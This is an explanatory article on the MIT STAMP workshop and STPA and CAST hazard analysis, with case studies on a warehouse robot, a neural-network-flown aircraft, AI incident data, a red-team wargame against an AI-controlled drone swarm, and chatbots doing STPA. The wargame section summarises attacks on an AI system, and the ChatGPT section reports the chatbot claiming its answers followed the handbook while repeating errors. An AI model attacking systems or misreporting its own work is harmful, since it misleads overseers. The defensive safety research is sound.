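# The MIT STAMP Workshop and the use of STPA in AI safety

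## What is the MIT STAMP Workshop, and what idea is it built on?

The MIT STAMP Workshop is a free annual meeting on preventing accidents in complex systems such as aircraft, hospitals, power plants and large online services. Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), held the first one in 2012. She runs it with John Thomas, also of MIT, and their research group, the Partnership for Systems Approaches to Safety and Security (PSASS). STAMP is short for System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes, Leveson's theory that accidents come from inadequate control of a system's behaviour. Most talks concern one of two methods based on the theory. Analysts use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find hazards before an accident, and Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory (CAST) to investigate an accident afterwards. A few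 recent speakers have applied these methods to AI systems.

Presenters come from industry, government and universities. MIT's *STAMP Workshop* web page lists fields from cars and air traffic control to chemicals, rail and workplace safety. *Key Insights and Findings from the STAMP Workshops at MIT* (Moreira and Lahoz, 2025), a review of the meetings from 2012 to 2024, reports attendees from 97 countries and presenters from 48. Boeing, General Motors, Embraer, Google and the US Air Force were among the main contributors.

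### Safety as a problem of control

Leveson argues that a system can hurt people even when every part does what its designers specified. She treats safety as a property of the whole system, including the people who operate it and the organisations around them. Engineers typically judge safety by checking how each component performs, as MIT News explained in its report on the first workshop. On that view, an accident starts when a component breaks, and the remedy is a better component or a spare one.

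Grady Lee, who founded a company with Leveson, found an example of this when he evaluated the US Ballistic Missile Defense System. He told the first workshop that each component worked well alone but that they had problems together. Codethink's *My experience of the MIT STAMP workshop 2020*, an engineer's account of that meeting, describes another example, an industrial cooling system with redundant sensors. Extra sensors should protect against the failure of any one of them, but these made the system less safe because the way they interacted could produce an unsafe state even when nothing was broken.

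*A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering* (Leveson, 2024) calls on engineers to shift their effort from making components reliable to enforcing constraints on how the system behaves. Someone or something has to enforce those constraints, so the basic unit of STAMP is a control loop.

A home heating system has all of these parts. The thermostat is the controller, and its command switches the boiler on or off. The heated house is the controlled process, and the temperature reading is the feedback. The process model is the controller's representation of what it controls, which is a stored number in a thermostat and a set of beliefs in a person. Suppose the thermostat hangs in a hallway that catches the afternoon sun. It reads 22 degrees and leaves the boiler off while a baby's room at the back of the house cools to 14. The sensor is accurate and the boiler and wiring work, but the process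 model is wrong about the house, so the command is wrong too. One could fairly call this a design fault, but each component would pass a test on its own.

The same loop applies to a human controller. Thomas, Klein and Holthaus (2026), in *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice*, taught this to workshop participants using the example of a Google engineer on call for a live online service. When a new release goes wrong, the engineer can command a rollback, which returns the service to its previous version. The feedback consists of error reports, customer complaints and the timeline of releases. The engineer should roll back if they believe that the service is returning errors and that the errors began with the new version. Either belief can be wrong. Monitoring tools may track the service's internal responses but not the ones customers see. The engineer may also see the errors but, hearing no complaints,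 conclude that customers are unaffected.

Thomas and colleagues also listed a cause outside the engineer's thinking and the software, which was a company culture that values fast releases over rolling back. Managers control engineers, and regulators control companies, each with their own commands, feedback and process models. STAMP analysts draw these control loops one above another in a diagram called a control structure. PSASS says its subject extends from government and management down to designers and operators, and that effective solutions usually require changes at all of these levels.

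### STPA and CAST

Both methods use a control structure. They differ in what the analyst already knows.

Analysts use STPA before an accident has happened. They begin with the losses that the people responsible want to prevent, which can include property damage as well as injury, as an attendee explained in Surfing Complexity's *Thoughts on STAMP* (2020). They then work out which states of the system, called hazards, could lead to those losses, which commands could cause the hazards, and why a controller might give those commands. The answers become requirements for the design.

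Analysts use CAST after a loss to find out why the existing controls did not prevent it. A presentation at the first workshop illustrates the kind of explanation they look for. Daijiang Suo, then a graduate student at Tsinghua University, re-examined a train accident that killed 40 people in China. Engineers had blamed lightning, which made a track circuit malfunction. Suo attributed the accident partly to poor communication between operators and partly to pressure to keep the train on schedule, neither of which a better track circuit would have fixed.

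Google has used both methods on its own products. In a talk listed in MIT's *2025 STAMP Workshop Program / Schedule* (2025), Ruben Barroso of Google compared CAST with a conventional root cause analysis of the same Google Maps incident, which involved misnamed cities. Google used STPA before release on another design, which the company had approved and was ready to ship. Thomas and colleagues reported that STPA exposed seven critical flaws in 26 hours of engineers' time. They also said it had prevented a major outage for every user in a region, which is harder to assess than the count of hours or flaws because the outage never happened.

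### The meetings from 2012 to 2026

Leveson held the first workshop on 17–19 April 2012 to mark the publication of her book *Engineering a Safer World*, which describes STAMP and STPA. Before the workshop, MIT News reported more than 200 registrants from 19 countries. The two days of talks were full, but registration was still open for the opening day of tutorials. MIT News later put the number of participants at more than 250. The talks already covered a wide range of subjects. For example, Marvin Dainoff of the Liberty Mutual Research Institute for Safety was using Leveson's technique to find out why people slip and fall in restaurant kitchens.

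The second meeting, on 26–28 March 2013, had the format that later ones kept. The agenda in *MIT STAMP/STPA Workshop update* (Leveson, 2013) listed a morning of tutorials and an afternoon of discussion groups, followed by two days of talks and posters. Entry was free. *STAMP news and conferences* (Leveson, 2014) reports that about 240 people from 20 countries came in spring 2014, with aviation the largest group and the car industry second. That year's programme included a track on security. Leveson wrote that she had not discussed this use of STAMP publicly until the previous December, because she waits until someone has tested new ideas on real systems in industry. *More about MIT STAMP Workshop 2015 plus a new dissertation* (Leveson, 2015) lists talks for March 2015 on radiation treatment, port security and light aircraft taking off in crosswinds, and a poster on the 2010 stock market "flash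 crash".

A series of European workshops developed alongside the MIT workshop. The Zurich University of Applied Sciences (ZHAW) hosted the fourth in September 2016 in collaboration with the MIT group, according to its *4th European STAMP Workshop 2016*.

The MIT meeting grew much larger during the pandemic. Leveson (2020), in *STAMP Virtual Workshop has been scheduled!*, announced that the event planned for the end of March would run online from 20 July to 6 August. A week of tutorials was followed by two weeks of talks, held for only a few hours a day so that people would not tire of video calls. MIT reports more than 2,000 participants. The Codethink engineer reported 2,200 registrations from 73 countries, far above the in-person attendance of 2019. These numbers are not quite comparable with the earlier ones, since a person who registered and watched a single talk counts the same as one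 who travelled to Boston for three days. The engineer missed the conversations in the breaks, though participants started a permanent online chat group that year.

The workshop kept its short days after the first pandemic year. In 2022 it ran for three hours a day from 6 to 10 June, according to *new STAMP training programme, MIT STAMP Workshop + Social (online meetup)*, a notice by the British safety consultant Whiteley (2022).

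By 2024 the organisers had moved to two rounds a year. On 5 June 2024, Mark Vernacchia, a former General Motors engineer, presented an analysis of a defibrillator for use by bystanders, in slides marked with the workshop's name (Vernacchia (2024)). MIT's *2024 STAMP Workshop Program (Virtual)* (2024), which covers an online round on 23–26 September, lists him again with the defibrillator. There were also two rounds in 2025. The March sessions included a tutorial on the 24th by Thomas (2025), *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, and a talk on the 26th by Vernacchia (2025), *The First Cross-Industry STPA Standard*. In his talk, Vernacchia announced that the standards body SAE was publishing its STPA standard that day. A free, virtual-only round took place on 22, 25, 29 and 30 September. MIT's use of "virtual" for the September rounds suggests that the earlier ones were held on campus in Cambridge,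 Massachusetts.

The 2026 workshop opened on 23 March with the rollback exercise by Thomas and colleagues, and the talks continued that week. MIT's registration page lists the next workshop, which is also free to all, but gives no date.

### What speakers present, and how much of it concerns AI

Tutorials take up a good part of every programme. Moreira and Lahoz counted 65 presentations between 2012 and 2024 that introduced or demonstrated the methods. In *STPA Introduction*, Thomas (2024) told newcomers that the short tutorials would help them follow the week's talks, but that proficiency takes training and practice with a qualified instructor. Most of the remaining time goes to case studies, which run ten to thirty minutes each in the September rounds. Each day of those rounds ends with an open discussion where any attendee can question the speakers. MIT's suggested topics for 2024 included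 what limits engineers should put on the use of probabilities, a subject of dispute between this community and traditional risk analysts.

The workshop's audience is friendly to STPA. The Codethink engineer, who uses the method, complained of "preaching to the converted" and of talks that gave few details because companies treat their analyses as intellectual property. The 2024 programme includes at least one example of the second problem, a talk on a military analysis in which the presenters, from the Brazilian firm AEL Sistemas, could show only made-up examples. People who found STPA useless also have little reason to attend. The talks are therefore good evidence of how practitioners use STPA, but weaker evidence that it works better than the alternatives.

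Still, the workshop does include unflattering results. A Czech team tried audit questions based on STAMP with three departments of the civil aviation authority, and one, which does technical audits, remained unconvinced. *Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (Thomas and Young, 2026), presented at that year's meeting, describes an audit of a government-funded STPA project that was falling short of its sponsor's expectations despite a very talented team.

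Moreira and Lahoz report that by 2024 the workshop was increasingly taking up AI safety, control systems based on machine learning, and autonomous vehicles. The September 2025 programme contains 22 talks, not counting the welcome, practice sessions, breaks, discussions and one untitled slot. Two of the talks (9 per cent) have AI in the title. One applies CAST to recorded AI incidents, and the other applies STPA to the social harms of AI systems. The description of a third talk, about aviation regulators, mentions AI as a technology that STPA might help with in future. Ten of the 22 talks are labelled "aviation", though one of these is about an electric cargo bicycle.

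Counting by title probably understates somewhat how many talks involve AI. The cargo bicycle can follow a person by itself, and another talk covers spacecraft that avoid collisions autonomously; either system might well contain machine learning. The same count for September 2024 gives just one talk in 23, about an uncrewed aircraft flown by a neural network, plus the defibrillator talk, which ended with possible AI requirements for future devices. A rise from one talk to two is too small to call a trend. No title or description in either September programme mentions large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots and AI agents.

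## How does STPA analyse a machine that relies on machine learning?

Analysts can use STPA on a machine-learning system without knowing how the model works inside. They place the model in a control loop, as they would a thermostat or a pilot, and work out what the machine could do if the model were wrong about the machine's surroundings. Gianpiero Negri, who heads the robotics safety centre at Amazon Robotics, did this for a warehouse robot in *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026), presented at the March 2026 workshop. The robot carries goods between storage and the stations where people pick orders. It shares the floor with those people day and night and moves at up to 2 metres per second, about the speed of a slow jog. A laser scanner and a depth camera feed the perception model, a neural network trained on example data to recognise people and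 objects.

### The four steps on a warehouse robot

Analysts start by defining losses and hazards. Negri listed three losses: a worker's injury or death, damage to the building or equipment, and downtime. The main hazard behind an injury is a robot that touches a worker or comes very close to one. A close pass often hurts nobody, but engineers cannot control whether the worker steps aside, so they try to prevent it. Negri turned each hazard into a constraint on the whole system. For example, the robot must stay further from a person than its braking distance, and it must slow to 1 metre per second within 2 metres of anyone.

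In the second step, analysts draw the control structure. Negri's has a human operator at the top, a navigation controller in the middle and the physical robot at the bottom. Inside the navigation controller, the perception model locates people and objects, a path planner chooses a route, and a motion controller drives the robot along it. The operator sees only periodic logs, and nothing checks whether a scene is unlike the perception model's training data. But Negri assumed these gaps when defining the baseline, so they are not findings of the analysis, and Amazon's current robots may not have them.

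The third step is to find unsafe control actions. Analysts consider four ways each command in the diagram could cause a hazard.

| How the command becomes unsafe | Example from Negri's robot |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | No stop command, although a person is within braking distance |
| The controller gives it in the wrong situation | The perception model sends a confident but wrong account of the scene |
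| It comes too early or too late | The robot starts moving again while a person is still 0.8 metres away |
| It lasts too long or ends too soon | The robot stays stopped for an object it has misread, with nobody near |

Negri identified nine unsafe control actions. Six belong to the motion controller, two to the perception model and one to the path planner. Thomas teaches analysts to write each unsafe control action in a fixed form that names the controller, the command, the way it goes wrong, the context and the hazard. In Negri's yellow-vest example, the entry would read "The motion controller does not give a stop command when a person is within braking distance, which leads to a robot too close to a worker." The context is essential because the need for a stop command depends on where the person is.

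The two perception entries depart slightly from the method. The perception model sends information to other software, which counts as feedback in Thomas's tutorial. Negri treated it as a command, so the model's errors have their own entries in the list.

Finally, analysts look for loss scenarios, the reasons an unsafe control action might happen. Suppose a worker in a yellow vest walks in front of the robot. The people in the training data were dressed differently, so the perception model produces a wrong output with high confidence. The motion controller's process model now has no person in it, and the robot keeps driving. The scanner, camera, computer and brakes all work, and the network runs as trained. Negri recorded the cause as a flawed process model with "no component failure".

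Several of the other eight scenarios in the talk also involve no broken part. In one, with 15 people and 8 robots present, small delays in components that each meet their specification add up to 116 milliseconds. In another, a change in the colour of the lighting lowers the model's accuracy from 98.2 to 91.7 per cent over three months without setting off an alarm. Analysts also consider why a correct command might have no effect. In one scenario, radio interference blocks an emergency stop command, and the robot cannot detect that it was sent.

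### From scenarios to requirements

Negri derived eight safety requirements from the analysis. One requires the motion controller to issue a stop command within 100 milliseconds of detecting a person within braking distance in 95 per cent of cases, and within 150 milliseconds in all cases. At 2 metres per second, a robot travels 0.20 metres before the command if the delay is 100 milliseconds and 0.30 metres if it is 150 milliseconds, and braking adds further distance. The requirement allows a 150-millisecond delay in up to 5 per cent of cases, although one of the nine unsafe control actions is a stop command that comes too late because of a delay of that length.

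The stopping time would not protect the worker in the yellow vest, because it is measured from when the robot detects a person, and in this scenario the robot never detects the worker. To address this, Negri requires the perception model to detect at least 98 per cent of hazards across 50,000 test scenarios. If each scenario tests one hazard, a model could miss 1,000 and still pass. The test also covers yellow vests only if somebody thinks to include them.

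It would also help to require the robot to slow to 0.5 metres per second within 2 seconds of meeting input unlike its training data. That is a long time here, since a robot that held its full speed until the last moment would travel 4 metres.

To meet this and five of the other requirements, Negri proposed a Runtime Safety Supervisor, a new controller between the human operator and the navigation software. One part monitors the perception model for unfamiliar input, falling accuracy, delays and failing sensors. Another predicts where the robot and the people around it are heading. A decision engine then chooses a response, such as slowing or stopping the robot. The operator also gets live figures on how well the robot detects hazards. For the detection target, however, Negri relied on the existing perception model and "extensive training". Training fell short in the vest scenario, so safety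 there depends largely on whether the monitor can recognise unfamiliar input when the perception model is confident.

All these numbers are design targets. Negri counted the eight requirements as satisfied, but only in theory. The analysis, design and simulation were still under way at the time of the talk, and Amazon had not yet scheduled the 30-day pilot with 10 robots. A six-month trial with 120 robots was to follow.

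### How fault trees and failure mode analysis differ

Engineers have long used two other methods to look for hazards. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), they list the ways each component can fail and trace the effects. In fault tree analysis, they start from an accident and work backwards through the combinations of failures that could produce it. Thomas objects that engineers using either method look for departures from intended behaviour, so they can overlook the accidents that concern Leveson, in which no part is broken.

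His standard example is NASA's Mars Polar Lander. As the spacecraft descended, its legs unfolded as planned and shook slightly. Sensors in the footpads detected the vibration and sent a brief signal, as designed. The computer registered the signal as a touchdown and shut off the engines, as specified. The spacecraft hit the surface at about 80 kilometres an hour.

Machine learning makes this problem harder because a learned model has no full specification to deviate from. Amazon's robot, for example, has no written definition of what a person looks like. Negri argued that older machine-safety standards assume engineers can specify behaviour completely at design time, list the possible faults and validate the machine once, and that none of these assumptions holds for a large fleet of robots that use AI.

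A competent team using FMEA would probably also list "perception model misses a person" as a failure, and Negri reported no FMEA of the same robot that would show otherwise. The advantage of STPA is that the analyst then asks why the controller would treat the way as clear, which leads towards causes such as clothing, lighting and crowding. But the team will only think of yellow vests if someone on it knows that warehouse workers wear them.

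### Does STPA find more?

The strongest published comparison is by Faisal Jamal, Kamran Arif, Arooba Arooj and John Thomas, who compared STPA with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), the standard review method in the process industries, at a fertiliser plant. In a HAZOP, a team reviews a plant's design and considers what would happen if a condition such as flow or pressure departed from its intended value. MIT dates the comparison to August 2022, and Leveson (2026) describes it in detail in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*.

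Both teams analysed the plant's system for removing carbon dioxide. The HAZOP team worked before the plant opened and produced 436 recommended actions, which independent reviewers checked for gaps. The plant later had a hydrogen fire. One contributing factor was that the design did not cut off a supply of seal gas when another unit, the methanator, shut down. The HAZOP had not identified the need for this cutoff. A separate team then applied STPA, using only information from before the plant opened and knowing nothing about the fire. The STPA team anticipated the causes and the eventual corrections. Leveson reports that this team was less than half the size of the HAZOP team, took less than half the time and knew the plant less well.

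According to Leveson, both methods found ordinary physical problems such as a blocked valve. The HAZOP was weaker at finding missing logic in the automation, missing feedback, conflicting commands from different controllers, and operators' wrong assumptions about what the automation would do. These problems are closer than a blocked valve to those in Negri's robot, which is a reason to take the result seriously for AI.

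The study was blind, but the choice of plant favoured STPA. The HAZOP had already missed the flaw behind the fire, so STPA could not do worse on that flaw. A fairer design would take many plants, including some where the HAZOP had caught the serious problems, and check whether STPA caught them too. Leveson also gives no count of STPA's recommendations to compare with the 436, so a reader cannot tell how many of them were useful. She says that very few scientific comparisons exist, and that many of them compared an expert HAZOP team with beginners in STPA. *Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System*, which compares the methods on a machine closer to Amazon's, lists established tools and standards as advantages of HAZOP, and a well-defined syntax and a system model as advantages of STPA.

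The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sponsored a larger evaluation, described in *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024). About 20 specialists from the FAA, NASA, the European and Brazilian regulators and the UN's aviation agency learned STPA and applied it to aircraft systems that had already passed the standard safety process. Another team collected records of what had gone wrong with the same systems in service, and the specialists saw these records only after their analysis.

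One of these systems was software that shuts down an engine stuck at high thrust, for example when pilots abandon a take-off. The same command is catastrophic in the air, and the software might give it if it wrongly determined the aircraft was on the ground. *Regulator Evaluations of STPA in Aviation* (vanHoudt and Thomas, 2025) reported three design flaws that could shut down both engines. One could do so without any failure if a pilot moved the thrust levers faster than usual in certain conditions. The service records contained two matching events, from 2016 and 2018. After the 2018 event, the aircraft landed safely but was stuck on the runway because the crew could not restart the engines. Mechanics found no failed part.

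The specialists then answered a survey. All of them said that STPA was a stronger way to identify critical assumptions about software and human behaviour. The survey also asked about the Boeing 737 MAX, the airliner that crashed twice, in 2018 and 2019, after its automation pushed the nose down. Asked whether STPA would catch those problems more reliably than current practice, 69 per cent said yes, 6 per cent said no and 25 per cent gave no answer, partly because some had missed the discussions. The percentages fit a group of 16, which would mean that eleven people said yes. All of the respondents already knew about the crashes.

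Thomas and Van Houdt acknowledge that the specialists gave their own views, not their agencies' positions, and did not apply STPA to a full certification project. A bigger weakness is that no second group repeated the conventional analysis. Fresh reviewers might have found some of the flaws with any method, especially since the design behind the 2018 event violated an existing regulation. The instructors may also have known where to look, since the report cites a 2014 workshop talk that applied STPA to this type of engine software.

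Thomas helped to develop STPA and co-wrote both the fertiliser study and the FAA report. He is also an author of a 2021 project, listed by MIT, in which staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission used STPA to find real flaws that other teams had overlooked. Regulators' staff co-wrote the FAA and nuclear reports, which adds some independence, but the case that STPA finds more than other methods would be much stronger with a blind comparison run by people who have no stake in STPA. The existing studies do make it hard to dismiss STPA as a new way to describe old findings, because it found real engine flaws that the standard process had missed.

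### What counts as a proper STPA

Results also depend on who does the analysis and how thoroughly, so a customer who pays for an STPA needs some way to judge its thoroughness. Negri's talk covered nine unsafe control actions and nine selected scenarios. A team that included Airbus Protect found 85 unsafe control actions and 327 loss scenarios for a drone that inspects aircraft, according to MIT's September 2025 programme.

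SAE International's 42-page *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries* (2025), known as J3307, defines the terms, steps and expected results of STPA. A company or government can cite it in a contract. Vernacchia, who chaired the task force behind it, explained that each part of the four steps has objectives, activities and results that the team must document. The standard also covers management support, the role of an experienced facilitator and a written implementation plan. A companion document, J3187, explains how to carry out the analysis.

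Vernacchia said in *Learnings from Creation of SAE J3307* (2025) that the task force took five years and included people from Google, Waymo, Boeing, MIT and the FAA. About 95 per cent of its members already practised STPA. The task force used SAE's existing FMEA standard as a template, which helped when a committee member objected that the text should be a recommendation and not a standard. Compliance shows that a team did the work and recorded it, but the team could still miss a scenario such as the yellow vest.

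In March 2026, Thomas and William Young, a consultant who created the security version of STPA, presented an audit of a multi-year government project on an important information system. They scored the project on 70 items from J3307, from 0 for "not addressed" to 3 for "fully addressed". Fifty-seven items scored 0, ten scored 1, one scored 2 and none scored 3, while two did not apply. The team had used STPA's terminology but skipped most of the required activities. It had no experienced facilitator, no formal training and no implementation plan. As the auditors acknowledged, SAE published the standard only in March 2025, so the team may have done much of its work before the criteria existed. The audit covers only one project, which was already in trouble, so it cannot show how common such problems are.

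Thomas and Young argued that without the audit, people might have blamed the method for the lack of progress. They are probably right about this project, since a team that skips most of the steps has not tested STPA. But if supporters blame every poor result on bad execution and credit every good one to the method, no result could be evidence against it. It also counts against STPA that talented engineers could spend years on it and get so little of it right. The auditors recommend two to five days of teaching, followed by a first project with a facilitator. Facilitators may be hard to find, since the role typically requires years of experience leading large, successful STPA projects, according to Thomas and Van Houdt.

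## What have workshop speakers found when they applied these methods to AI?

In most workshop talks on AI, the AI is part of the system being analyzed. Negri took this approach with Amazon's robot, and other speakers have taken it with an experimental military aircraft, a set of recorded AI incidents and a group of surveillance drones. Thomas has also tried using a chatbot to do the analysis. Success at one of these uses implies little about the other, since STPA could find serious flaws in an AI-controlled aircraft even if no chatbot could carry out an STPA.

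### A neural network at the controls of an aircraft

In July 2023, the US Air Force's 40th Flight Test Squadron flew an XQ-58A, a large uncrewed jet, controlled by a neural network. Engineers had trained the network in simulation by deep reinforcement learning, in which software learns through trial and error which actions earn a reward. A separate programme had developed the aircraft. After the usual airworthiness and safety reviews and before the flight tests, Ryan Bowers of the squadron worked with Thomas on an STPA to find out what could still go wrong.

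*STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) describes an aircraft that already had several layers of protection. The aircraft's own computer capped the size of each command from the network and disconnected the network if the aircraft went beyond set limits of speed or altitude. The network's developers had trained it to stay inside the limits and had built in a second disconnect. The test team had rules for when to abort, and a remote pilot could switch the network off at any time. The analysts assumed the network "could do anything at any time" instead of trying to predict its behavior, and they asked whether the protections would be enough.

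Workshop speakers found that command limiters would not prevent a neural network from flying an aircraft dangerously. The limiters checked each command separately, so a fast roll and a hard pull-up could both pass even if the combination was dangerous. They also did not account for earlier commands, so the network could rock the aircraft back and forth in growing swings without sending any single command that was too large.

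Another problem was that engineers could not easily change the automatic disconnect's speed and altitude limits. Testers would normally want to set a false floor high above the ground and check that the disconnect worked there. On this aircraft, they could only test it by flying to the real limits.

The remote pilot also had no direct sign of what the network was doing. The display showed whether "autonomy mode" was on, but the network was not always in control in that mode. In the original paper's abstract, reproduced in MIT AeroAstro's *"Safety implications of autonomous vehicles" wins Best Paper at 2023 Symposium*, Bowers and Thomas called some of the resulting mix-ups potentially catastrophic. They also wrote that a scripted manoeuvre for handing the aircraft safely back to a human introduced new risks.

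All of these flaws are outside the neural network, and a conventional autopilot behind the same limiters and display could have run into most of them. The analysts therefore did useful work without understanding the model, but the study doesn't show how well the network flies. Treating the network as a black box was also practical here because it could send only a few kinds of command, mainly for roll, pull and throttle.

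As in the FAA evaluation, Bowers and Thomas reported no second conventional review for comparison, so it is hard to say how much of the credit belongs to STPA. They also did not report whether the new protections were ever used in flight. The work took three sessions totalling 11 days, including training. The design was already fixed, so the team had to cover some flaws with extra test procedures, which Bowers and Thomas called "band-aids". They recommended doing STPA during design and allowing at least five days for a detailed analysis.

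This is early work by AI standards, and later researchers have tried to look more closely at the network itself. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Schumeg and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version of STPA for reinforcement learning. Analysts split the task into phases and smaller subtasks, then make small changes to the network's situation or actions to see where its behaviour becomes hazardous. This could reveal weaknesses that Bowers and Thomas could not have found, because they deliberately left the network out of their analysis.

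### What went wrong in recorded AI incidents

Matt Walsh and David Schulker, data scientists at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, started with past incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm and near misses involving AI. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) had labelled part of the database by type of harm, using the framework described in its *Adding structure to AI Harm*. *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems* (Walsh and Schulker, 2025) focuses on cases where AI played a meaningful role and somebody or something suffered tangible harm or came close to it. This leaves out less tangible harms, so the results don't measure how common those are.

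Across 100 incidents, they identified seven kinds of loss and 14 hazards. The most common losses were injury or death and property damage. These were caused mainly by AI systems that move, but also by software that advises on medical decisions. A common hazard behind them was failing to keep a minimum distance, which was also the main concern with Amazon's robot. Other people lost their freedom, income or benefits, mostly because of software used in courts, workplaces and social services.

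Walsh and Schulker concluded that neither the losses nor the hazards were specific to AI. For example, a person can lose a benefit because of a clerk's mistake or a model's. They thought that the unsafe control actions, their causes and the remedies might be more specific to AI, but counting losses and hazards cannot show whether they are.

MIT's programme describes the project as an application of CAST to nearly 100 incidents. The talk goes through all of CAST's steps for only one incident, which Walsh, Schulker and Davison (2025) had also presented at the March round. In that incident, a health system used a machine-learning model to choose patients for an expensive programme of extra care. Patients with a risk score above the 97th percentile got a place automatically, and those above the 55th were referred for evaluation. A later analysis found that Black patients in the programme were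 significantly sicker than white patients with the same score, which suggested that other Black patients who needed the care were not getting it.

The immediate cause was that developers trained the model to predict patients' future costs from past insurance claims and treated cost as a stand-in for medical need. Some groups don't use all the essential care they need, so their claims are low and the model gave them low scores.

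The next step in CAST is to explain why each controller acted as it did. The engineers knew little about the medical and social context and had no better measure of need available. Hospital administrators approved a model whose workings they could not see. Doctors trusted the scores and showed a similar bias when they assigned patients themselves. None of these groups received feedback on the results of the model's decisions.

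Walsh and Schulker made four recommendations:

- Include medical experts and a diverse panel in the design and review of the model.
- Predict something closer to need, such as a patient's number of active chronic conditions.
- Publish anonymised results so that doctors, administrators and patients can spot differences between groups.
- Consider other ways to divide the work, such as having the model advise doctors or audit their decisions.

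They warned that giving doctors more say would help only if the doctors did not share the model's bias. This matters beyond hospitals because "keep a human in the loop" is a common answer to worries about AI.

CAST explained why people approved the model and why nobody noticed the harm sooner, though a good statistician could have found the problem with insurance claims without it. But one worked example is weak evidence for the speakers' broader claim that certain unsafe control actions recur across AI systems. CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* partly supports their other main conclusion, that the causes go beyond the AI itself. CSET warns that safety measures aimed only at models could miss failures of human oversight and harms from how organisations use AI. But CSET drew on the same database, so any bias in which incidents people report affects both studies.

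A method like this is needed in practice. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that a draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI called for root cause analysis of incidents, but that processes for reporting and analysing incidents were still underdeveloped.

### A wargame between attackers and defenders

In March 2026, the Carnegie Mellon group turned to STPA-Sec, the version of STPA for deliberate attacks. *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) described an exercise about an imagined system in which one person supervises a swarm of drones guarding a base. An AI agent passes the person's instructions to the drones, and a computer vision model looks for intruders. The group wanted to know how well defenders could choose protections using STPA-Sec, and how much attackers could still achieve.

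The attackers used a modified form of STPA-Sec. Earlier research at the institute had found that red teams, which test generative AI by attacking it, tend to focus on the model and overlook the wider system and real-world harm. Walsh and colleagues therefore had the attackers begin with the losses they wanted to cause. The attackers did not know how the defenders had built the system, so they worked out what any such system would have to do and used that to look for unsafe control actions.

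Both teams listed the same four losses, but the defenders ranked death and injury first, while the attackers ranked the loss of sensitive information first. The teams also found most of the same hazards, though the defenders missed that a drone could become uncontrollable.

The attackers proposed 21 attacks. Of these, 20 were relevant to the defenders' system, 11 were ones the defenders had not anticipated, and 10 were at least partly successful. The totals do not show how many of the unanticipated attacks succeeded. If nearly all the successful attacks were ones the defenders had not anticipated, then anticipating an attack probably helped to stop it.

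A single exercise like this can show that both teams were able to use the method, and it gives the defenders a list of gaps to fix. It also shows that an STPA-Sec analysis can miss about half of the attacks a determined opponent thinks of, so it is risky to treat a finished analysis as complete. It cannot show whether STPA-Sec helped, because defenders using an ordinary security checklist might have missed 18 of the 21 attacks, or only five. The attackers might also have done just as well without systems theory.

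The percentages would be unreliable even with a comparison group. Two other teams could easily have produced different ones, and attackers can raise or lower a success rate by adding variations on one idea. Because both teams used related methods, they may also have missed the same problems, which a third team would have found. Walsh and colleagues concluded that at least one outcome needed practical testing. They proposed wargames partly as a way to identify which protections need such tests, and the exercise supports that more modest use well.

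### Language models as STPA analysts

In 2024, Thomas tested ChatGPT as an STPA analyst after hearing that teams were already using it on safety-critical systems. In *Using ChatGPT to do STPA*, Thomas (2024) reported giving it the official STPA handbook and asking for the losses and hazards of a telecommunications satellite. Identifying these is only the first part of STPA's first step.

ChatGPT first listed component failures, such as a malfunction in the temperature control system, when it should have listed states of the whole satellite, such as an unstable orbit. When Thomas pointed this out, it reworded its answers and wrote that they followed the handbook, but made the same mistake again. It corrected only the errors he spelled out and sometimes stopped applying a rule it had followed earlier.

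Thomas had two acceptable hazards after working with ChatGPT for about two hours and 22 prompts, while earlier human analysts had listed three. He estimated that a motivated beginner would need one to three rounds of feedback and 10 to 20 minutes, which makes the chatbot roughly ten times slower. The estimate excludes the 20 to 30 minutes the beginner would spend learning the method, and Thomas based it on his teaching experience rather than timing a person on the same task. He acknowledged that he had used simple prompts on a single case and that ChatGPT would probably improve.

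His greater worry was that the wrong answers looked reasonable. To explain the danger, he drew a control loop in which the expert controls ChatGPT. One unsafe control action is accepting an incomplete analysis. The expert could do this because the chatbot's answers sound confident, or because it produces so much text so quickly that the expert only skims it for familiar mistakes.

Studies from 2025 had mixed results. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell, Sujan and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT and Google's Gemini work alone on STPA and another systems-based method. Both chatbots failed to use systems thinking or to build on their own earlier answers, although ChatGPT generally did better.

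A test in which people did the first two steps had a more favourable result. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the losses, the hazards and a picture of the control structure for an aircraft's wheel brakes, then asked it for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. Reviewers familiar with STPA rated 39 of the unsafe control actions (78 per cent) and 49 of the scenarios (98 per cent) correct and useful.

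The second figure is too high. The researchers had included hazards from other examples in the handbook, and 22 of the 50 scenarios were about those, yet the reviewers marked all 22 as correct and useful. One describes a satellite that cannot send back scientific data, which has nothing to do with wheel brakes. Another scenario is simply that a wing breaks. The brake example also comes from the handbook, which is public, so GPT-4o may have seen it in training. And the reviewers judged only what the model wrote, so the percentages do not account for scenarios it left out.

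Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) dealt with part of the omission problem in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* by putting the model inside a stricter program. After the model lists the controllers and their commands, the program creates four blank entries for each command, one for each way it can be unsafe. The model must fill in every entry or explain why that entry does not apply. However, the model can still omit a controller or command from the initial list.

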